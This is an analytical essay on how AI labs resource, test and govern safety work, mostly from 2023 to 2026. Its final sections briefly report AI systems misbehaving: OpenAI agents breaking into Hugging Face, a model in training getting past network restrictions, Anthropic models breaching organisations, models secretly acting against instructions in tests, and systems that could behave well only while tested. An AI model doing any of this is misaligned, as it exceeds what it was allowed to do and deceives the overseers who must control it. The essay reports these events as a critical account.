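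Altman wrote his essay with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains.

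Despite their rivalry, both companies want safety to be a condition of further progress, and they want that condition to apply to everyone. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. But the two companies have chosen to measure different things. A waiting period limits how soon a company can use a model on its own research, while a perplexity threshold limits how good the underlying model can get, so a company that did well under one rule might do badly under the other.

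OpenAI is taking a risk by publishing its perplexity figures. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled an AI race and found that better information makes it more dangerous. The teams in their model cannot make a deal, so they can use what they know about a rival's position only to decide how hard to compete. OpenAI hopes to use its figures as the basis for a deal, but if none follows, it will have shown its competitors how far ahead or behind they are.

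At the end of September the White House persuaded the main American developers to sign a safety accord. It is only "morally binding", but it gave them the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards, which competition law had made risky. Washington and Beijing are setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators, although Zvi says that neither gives them the full employee-like access it promised. Outsiders previously had to take Anthropic's word for how much AI was speeding up its work, but METR has now published one useful result. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, METR found that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

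None of this limits how fast the companies may go. On November 30 OpenAI said that it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It also said that its September pause in training had come at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently released new models.

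Anthropic has also adopted its own waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. It currently waits 14 days, with no competitor bound to do the same. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

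## What safety teams receive: computing power, staff and permission to publish

A company in a race also has to decide how much of its resources to give to research that may not help it win. Computing power, or compute, is the resource it can least spare, meaning time on the specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) that train and run AI models. Even a rich developer has to wait for chips, data centres and electricity. The company uses the same chips to train its next model, answer customers' questions and run researchers' experiments, so more time for one of these leaves less for the others.

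Alignment research can use a lot of compute. To learn whether a training method teaches a model to deceive people, researchers have to train the model, usually several times with small changes. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one. A team without GPUs can't test its ideas on the systems it is worried about.

A company can gradually deprive a safety team of resources without anyone deciding to close it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reports that OpenAI's leaders reassessed the compute budget every quarter, and that researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects between reviews. A manager can turn down one such request because a launch is close and the next because customers are waiting, and each refusal may be reasonable. But as refusals accumulate, the team's larger projects stall, and some of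 its members leave to do that work elsewhere. If the company then closes what remains of the team, outsiders see only the closure, which by that point looks like a routine reorganization.

### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

The best-documented case is Superalignment, a team OpenAI launched on July 5, 2023, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on "vast amounts of compute". To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Nearly all of this work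 requires large models and many chips.

In July 2023, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. People soon shortened this. OODA Loop, a technology news site, relayed a team member's account that described the promise as 20 percent of the company's compute. The original wording was narrower, because "to date" limited the base to what OpenAI had secured by then. It was also vague, because "secured" could mean only chips already running or could include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem, not specifically to the new team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work done elsewhere in the company toward the 20 percent.

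Nobody told the team how to spread the 20 percent over four years, according to one of Kahn's sources. The figure might have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

To see how much the interpretation matters, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and its total then tripled every year. Each percentage is a share of the company's total for that year.

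| Year | Company's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 2 units a year, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Tripling is a realistic assumption. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

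So OpenAI could have kept its promise to the letter, on the most generous reading, and still have been devoting less than 1 percent of its compute to superintelligence alignment by the fourth year. That would not have been a cut, since twenty units support at least as much research in year four as in year one. But the team wanted to learn how to control the most capable models, and experiments on those models need more compute as the models grow. Percentages can also make a critic's case look stronger than it is. Two percent of OpenAI's total in year four would have sounded small, but it would have been 54 units, far more than the company promised.

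### What the team received

The shrinking share can't explain what happened to Superalignment, because the team lasted only ten months. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent even of the July 2023 base. OpenAI routinely refused its leaders' requests for flex capacity. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, usually told them, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not comment.

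Leike, a leader of the team, described similar problems in his resignation thread of May 17, 2024. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that its research was getting harder and harder to do. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society.

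Kahn's sources disagree about when the compute shortage began. Five said that it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence once Altman returned. They believed nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. The first account would mean that a public commitment by the company depended in practice on one executive's reputation, and the second that OpenAI's leaders had never arranged to honour it.

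All six sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their equity. The team member in OODA Loop's summary, who also described frequent refusals, may be one of the six. But the sources agree with Leike, who spoke under his own name. They also describe the budget process in enough detail that OpenAI could have corrected their account, and the company could have published the team's allocation at any point.

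OpenAI could also have argued that the promise still had three years to run. If most of the compute was due in later years, a team that got 1 or 2 percent in its first year was on schedule. OpenAI could make that argument until it closed the team, and even then it could still have given the compute to other groups working on the same problem. Whether it did is unknown, and OpenAI has not published an accounting that would let outsiders check.

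In December 2023 the team released a study in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, a far stronger model. The setup was an analogy for a future in which people have to supervise systems smarter than they are. GPT-4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own best. The team therefore had some access to OpenAI's strongest model, so "starved" is too strong if it means that the team got nothing. But one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

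### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman first responded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The next day he and Greg Brockman posted a longer statement. They thanked Leike and said the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing, "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", but did not mention the 20 percent.

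Kahn reads the statement as a shift from theory about future models to testing the ones in development. This slightly overstates the contrast, because *Introducing Superalignment* had also said that researchers could study many of these problems on existing models. The disagreement between Leike and his employers was more about how far ahead to look. Testing each new model closely will catch that model's faults, but it may reveal little about a system that can recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. Superalignment was meant to solve that sort of problem before it arose.

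OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the company's case but conceded that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. A sensible argument for the change is that alignment researchers who sit with the people training a model can change how it is trained, while a separate team may write papers that nobody at the company uses. The drawback is that it is difficult for anybody to notice that safety work has shrunk once it is spread across the company. A separate team has its own budget, which its leader can defend and a journalist can ask about.

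John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over the alignment work, left for Anthropic less than three months later. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on research. He said he wasn't leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to investing in the area. His statement deserves weight because he had seen the budgets after Leike left, though a co-founder on good terms with his old colleagues would probably say the same thing anyway.

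### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo said that of about 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI, only about 16 were left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists ten of those who had gone, including Schulman, Sutskever and Leike.

Kokotajlo made his count after leaving in April, though he still had friends at OpenAI. He didn't publish a list or say exactly who qualified. Counting everyone who worked on ChatGPT's safety filters would have produced a much higher total. Still, the named departures make the scale of the loss believable. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its "track record" and its scientific approach to risk, but didn't offer a different number.

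The change looks larger as a share of total staff. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 by October 2024. By Kokotajlo's figures, long-term safety researchers fell from roughly 4 percent of the staff to roughly 1 percent. Much of the hiring was for sales, engineering and support, which any fast-growing company needs, so the percentage reflects OpenAI's changing business more than the amount of safety research it did.

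He told Goldman that the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that he thought people were "individually giving up". He could not speak for everyone who left, and he acknowledged that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. His own explanation was that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, and that its leaders were marginalizing people who thought about this. Goldman also cited Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent AI researchers who considered such fears overhyped and AGI decades away. Anyone who agreed with them in 2024 would have considered the shift of resources good management.

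### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage's team had a broader job than Superalignment's. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world could cope with increasingly capable AI. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which he published in October 2024, gave three reasons: he had too little time and freedom to publish, he wanted to be less biased, and he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he thought they needed to hear. He couldn't say which mattered most.

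His post is much less hostile than the coverage of it suggested. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when it matters. He praised recent additions to the board and told most people considering a job at OpenAI to take it. Nothing in the post shows that he was being diplomatic or that his advice had gone unheeded, though some readers guessed both and they may be right.

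OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team as he left. Its economists went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined other groups. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on policy questions such as tests for dangerous capabilities, left soon afterwards. In a farewell message, she told colleagues that she couldn't see a place to continue that kind of work there, and that the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture had unsettled her. She also asked them to consider that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

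She repeated the main points under oath in May 2026, as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, Campbell testified that during her years there the company had become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI had offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs inside the company, but none of those she saw would have let her do the work she wanted. (The report has her learning at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close as well. OpenAI had in fact closed it that May.)

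In cross-examination, OpenAI's side made an argument about money. Developing AI takes enormous computing power, which OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell accepted that commercial products needed this computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint, because his team wanted more compute and somebody had to pay for it. OpenAI now argues that some alignment research depends on frontier models and "significant compute", which few independent researchers can get. If so, selling products helps to pay for safety research, provided the company lets its safety researchers use the chips. Campbell's point holds better for her own field, since studying how governments might handle AGI takes people and time but very few GPUs.

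Brundage had arranged to hand some of his projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public and to keep its work in line with that mission. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 and called this an ordinary reorganisation. It moved the members to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

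In that role Achiam testified for the defence in Musk's lawsuit. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was one of several witnesses who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. He and Campbell had worked on closely related questions, and he had taken over projects from her team, but they gave the court opposite impressions of OpenAI. Each had reasons for their view. Campbell had left because she saw no room for her work, and Achiam still had a senior job there.

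The end of Mission Alignment is by itself weak evidence about research, because a team of seven that dealt largely with communication would have used hardly any compute. The turnover is stronger evidence, because an employee who wanted to work on OpenAI's readiness for AGI would have had to change teams at least twice in three years, and such moves usually disrupt projects.

### What former xAI staff said

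In January 2026 CNN reported that xAI's safety team, already small by industry standards, had lost several people in the weeks before users of the company's chatbot, Grok, began making sexualised images of real women and children. The head of product safety was among those who left. A source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about limits on what Grok would produce.

In February, as engineers and two co-founders left xAI, The Verge quoted a former employee who said that "safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

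Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at xAI, and contrasted this with powerless departments that exist to reassure outsiders. The company had restricted Grok's editing of images of real people in January, after regulators in several countries intervened. It had also published a risk management framework in August 2025, so some people there had been working on safety.

Both of The Verge's sources were anonymous, and "dead" is an impression, but the company's own product, Grok, provides unusually good evidence for their account. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) lists racist messages, nonconsensual images of adults and explicit images of children among Grok's failures. Other developers had blocked most such requests for years, which suggests that xAI lacked people, authority or interest more than technique. Musk's reply doesn't show which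 of these it lacked. Making safety everyone's job can work if managers enforce it, but it also leaves no safety budget to examine.

Musk's position was also awkward because he was suing OpenAI for neglecting safety while former staff were describing xAI this way. Axios reported that OpenAI's lawyer spent hours implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge.

### Permission to publish

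Researchers also need permission to publish. A company can fund a study generously and then keep the result to itself, which prevents governments and competitors from learning from it. Some restrictions are easy to justify, because a paper might reveal a commercial secret or teach someone how to misuse a model. The former insiders object instead to companies withholding findings because they are embarrassing or politically inconvenient.

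Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in 2020 began with a dispute over publishing a paper about the risks of large language models. Reuters reported that December that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over publication decisions. Brundage, who had helped write several versions of the publication rules, was milder. He thought some constraints were reasonable, but said OpenAI had become so prominent, and examined its papers from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on everything he cared about. He did not identify a paper that the company had blocked. The two accounts make it likely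 that review became stricter by 2024, but they don't show that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding.

Tom Cunningham, an economist in the group that had moved from Brundage's team to Chatterji's, left OpenAI in September 2025. That December, Wired reported that in a parting message to colleagues he had described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy. It had been more willing in 2023, when its researchers helped write a widely cited paper estimating that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models.

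OpenAI responded that it had widened the scope of its economic research since hiring Chatterji. After Cunningham left, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the company releasing the technology, was also expected to build solutions. That describes a company's duties reasonably well but a research group's poorly, because an economist's finding that AI is putting young people out of work would be useful even if the economist had no solution to offer. Cunningham went to METR, where he can publish on AI without OpenAI's approval.

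Google DeepMind's restrictions seem to have more to do with competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that the company had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming to retaliate against OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, and Google DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The same week, it released a paper of well over 100 pages on its approach to AGI safety.

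OpenAI has also continued to publish some unflattering research. In September 2025, it and the outside evaluator Apollo Research reported that in tests, frontier models, including OpenAI's own, sometimes secretly acted against instructions. The company therefore does not block all bad news. The accounts fit better with review that becomes stricter when a paper bears on regulation, jobs or a competitor, and Cunningham's subject touched all three.

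### What the companies disclose

The companies could most simply answer the claim that safety teams are short of resources by publishing figures, but they have mostly offered more limited information. In early 2026 OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The grant supports people outside the company, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't show what OpenAI's own researchers receive. OpenAI had also advertised a single well-paid post in December 2025, for a new head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity. It filled the post two months later with someone from Anthropic.

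Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39 percent the previous year and by 37 percent so far that year. This growth counts against the idea that every developer was shedding safety staff. But Google DeepMind was growing too, and without headcounts for both the team and the company, nobody can work out whether the team's share of staff rose.

The news from Anthropic since the incidents of summer 2026 is about staff. Zarkesh, a critic who had just left, praised the transfer of capabilities researchers to safety work. Praise from such a critic is good evidence that something changed, but Zarkesh does not say how many researchers moved.

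Better figures would need an agreed definition of safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could increase its reported safety budget by relabelling that work. A developer could instead report how many GPU-hours each alignment and safety-testing team requested in a quarter and how many it received. Competitors might welcome this, since Brundage blames some of the industry's corner-cutting on companies' inability to verify one another's safety efforts. The embedded evaluators now entering Anthropic and OpenAI could check these figures without publishing the rest of the compute budget. They could also check whether Anthropic moved computing power along with the researchers it reassigned to safety work.

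## How launch dates and revenue shape safety testing

Safety staff need time as well as computing power. Executives often set a launch date before anyone has finished testing the model, sometimes to get ahead of a competitor's announcement. Most testing comes late, so if training overruns and the date stays fixed, testers have less time.

### From a trained model to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for releasing a model. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

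| Stage | What happens | What a fixed date can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model ready | Training produces a version that OpenAI might release | Testers start on an unfinished version (a checkpoint) that differs from the final one |
| Capability tests | Automated tests look for dangerous abilities, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower "deep dives" by experts | Staff rely on the automated scores |
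| Outside testers | Independent groups examine the model "when available and feasible" | They get a few days, or no access |
| Safeguards | Staff build filters and monitoring and measure how well they work | Staff have less time to attack their own defences |
| Sign-off | The advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy decides | Saying no means cancelling an announced launch |
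| Launch | Customers get the model, and OpenAI publishes a system card | The system card comes out late |

OpenAI sets no minimum time for any of these stages. Its leaders can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster", so members can ask for more time but can't require it.

### GPT-4 in India, 2022

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint deployment safety board that had to approve major releases of their shared technology. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had skipped this step in 2022, when it tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected himself and said that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not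 reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

The board therefore had no time to examine the test before it began, and OpenAI's own directors reportedly heard about it from an employee. Microsoft described the test as small, and nobody has reported serious harm from it. But Kokotajlo was right about something Microsoft had flatly denied, which counts in favour of his other claims. Microsoft had a product to improve and ran the test without waiting for permission, around the time OpenAI was giving GPT-4 roughly six months of safety work, a period critics later held up as the standard.

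### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that safety staff felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. They completed those tests in about a week. One of the three complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

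A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the company was rethinking its approach because this had not been the best way to do it. The company and its critics largely agree that the process was rushed, but disagree about whether that made the tests worse.

According to GPT-4o's system card, which came out in August, more than 100 outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June. They started about two months before the launch and continued for more than a month after it, so it is too strong to say that OpenAI tested the model in a week.

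The Wall Street Journal later reported that a post-launch analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The system card rated persuasion as a "medium" risk, the highest level at which the rules of the time permitted a release. A longer test would therefore probably not have stopped the launch, but OpenAI would have learned how close the model was to the limit before millions of people had it. OpenAI did delay GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month that June to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content.

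### Days to test o3, April 2025

The complaint became much broader in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, had days for work that had once taken months. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who said that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less", and adds that some testers had less than a week.

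OpenAI replied that automated tests had made safety testing more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

How well automation makes up for shorter testing depends on what the testers are looking for. A person who worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Suppose that testers take 60 days on average to find such an ability, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. Six months of testing would then find it about 95 percent of the time, and one week about 11 percent. If automation let testers do ten days of work in one, a week would find it about 69 percent of the time. This big improvement applies only to abilities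 that automated tests can detect, and someone has to think of a danger before they can write a test for it. GPT-4's testers needed two months because they were still finding out what to look for.

The newspaper's eight sources were all anonymous. METR, which had tested o3 before its release, publicly supported part of their account, writing that it had done its evaluation "in a relatively short time".

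In one of the report's two more technical complaints, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test an intermediate version of a model, or checkpoint, and release a later one. OpenAI answered that the two versions were nearly identical, which outsiders can't check without access to both.

The other complaint was about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on specialised material. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may still contain a lot of information about them, and someone who fine-tunes it on virology papers may be able to extract it. A test that uses only ordinary questions can miss this. OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models, but reportedly did so only with older, weaker ones.

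Four days after the report appeared, OpenAI published the revised Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler noticed that it no longer generally required tests of fine-tuned models and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He was right that OpenAI had reduced the requirement and had done so quietly. The new text asks for fine-tuning only in certain cases, such as when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, and the list of twelve changes at the back does not mention the reduction. Adler also said that he was "overall happy" with the update, which the more hostile coverage tended to leave out.

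OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A company that decides for itself which models count as frontier models can skip safety testing altogether by deciding that a model doesn't qualify.

### Testing periods in 2026

These disputes are now in the past, and the old comparison between months and days of testing is hard to repeat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI now spreads testing over a longer period instead of treating it mainly as a block of time between training and launch, so the last week before a launch matters less than it did for GPT-4o.

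OpenAI does not say how many days each review takes, but the release of GPT-6 Astra gives one indication. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It began releasing the model four weeks later, on September 3. OpenAI had done some testing before August 6, so testing took longer than four weeks in total. Still, four weeks is much less than the six months that GPT-4 received, and OpenAI considers Astra far more dangerous.

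A return to six months of testing would be difficult anyway. By February 2026 OpenAI had shipped more than 20 model updates in a year, according to Tech Brew, or about one every two and a half weeks. If each had spent six months in testing, about ten would have been in testing at any time. Many of those updates were small and needed less work, but OpenAI had already accepted that the pace of releases would determine how it tested models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it could now improve models more often and that its evaluations had to keep up with "this faster cadence".

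Outside scrutiny is still limited. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November that much of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic remained in-house. Anthropic had just published a paper arguing that single-question tests can miss how a model behaves in a long conversation, where a user can gradually change the context. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar view in October. Longer conversations take longer to test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development.

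### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards.

Critics read this as permission to join a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race was "speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone".

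The conditions that OpenAI attached make the clause narrower than that. The company must:

- confirm rigorously that the rival's release has happened;
- judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- announce publicly that it is making the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause is based on marginal risk. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one unguarded model, strict filters on a second one protect people less than they used to. The argument is sound if the two models are about equally capable, but it fails if the second is better at the dangerous task or has hundreds of millions of users while the first has few.

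Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60 percent. The fourth condition would let OpenAI drop to 61 percent if its leaders judged the extra risk to be small. If every developer adopted the same condition, they could all drop to just above 60 percent, but no lower. The condition therefore prevents an endless race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful developer determine how low the others may go.

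OpenAI's use of the clause then depends on the second condition, which its own leaders would judge while a competitor was taking their customers. No outside body has to agree. The public announcement is the best protection because it would at least prompt public debate. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause so far, and its posts about Astra in August 2026 describe tighter safeguards.

### Advertising, adult content and the Pentagon

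A launch can also go wrong even if the company skips no tests. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as the company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the first version to follow those rules but worried about later ones, because advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", as she wrote in a New York Times essay quoted by Tech Brew. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she thought this gave advertisers unusual scope to manipulate them. She compared OpenAI's direction with Facebook's.

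Her essay makes a prediction that one resignation can't confirm, but it is plausible, since Altman himself had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. It would also be harder for outsiders to notice if she is right, because OpenAI's 2025 framework removed persuasion from the dangers it tests for. OpenAI said it would rely on usage rules and monitoring for misuse instead. That may be reasonable for election propaganda, where OpenAI can catch a customer breaking the rules, but it works less well when OpenAI itself has a financial reason to make the chatbot more persuasive.

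Adler's criticism of OpenAI's plan to allow adult content was also about missing evidence. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, and said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems that had made it cautious. Adler had led product safety at the company in 2021, when it banned such material after finding that users often steered one customer's role-playing game towards sex, including violent scenes. He doubted that it was wise to offer erotica to people already emotionally attached to a chatbot, though he didn't object to adults reading it. He asked OpenAI to prove that the problems had eased.

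OpenAI had just published figures showing that, in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed signs of planning suicide. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Adler gave the company credit for publishing the figures but pointed out that it had released no earlier ones for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the rates had improved.

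OpenAI did not launch the feature in December, as it had announced it would. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed the feature, lost her job in January for a reason she disputes. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company's critics were among those who had asked it to give up the launch date.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned the same month over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought AI had a proper role in national security, but said that surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation, and that the company had rushed the announcement before defining the limits. She called this mainly a governance concern. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* reports that Altman had already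 conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI amended the contract within days and also said that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The amendment supports her point about haste, because the company could have settled the wording before it announced the deal.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

If dates and revenue always won, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have stopped anything in the second half of 2026. Both of them did.

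| When | Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August 7 | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules | Its tests could not rule out Critical cyber abilities |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and keeps its largest planned run on hold | Hugging Face and the Astra results |
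| Announced August 31 | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks and halts external cyber evaluations | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra to selected organisations first and keeps its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers | OpenAI had rated the model Critical |
| Late September | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training had got past network restrictions on September 20 |
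| Reported September 28 | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

IThome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's November post, gives the length of the September pause. The report about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from the Wall Street Journal. In November, OpenAI itself cited that model as one it was holding back until it could meet its safety standards.

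GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the critics. OpenAI gave up its launch date after a bad test result, before the public had the model, even though a new flagship would have been useful ahead of its planned share sale. But the decision became public eight days after the September 20 incident, when executives had fresh reason to be nervous, and it is impossible to know what they would have done without the incident.

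The slowdown on Astra also counts in OpenAI's favour. It followed from a rule that OpenAI had written more than a year earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted, and Marcus had predicted that such rules would give way under pressure. But OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, OpenAI was still promising that update, and some Astra training was continuing under the new controls. Those controls may well have been good enough, but OpenAI had published no Critical standard to judge them against.

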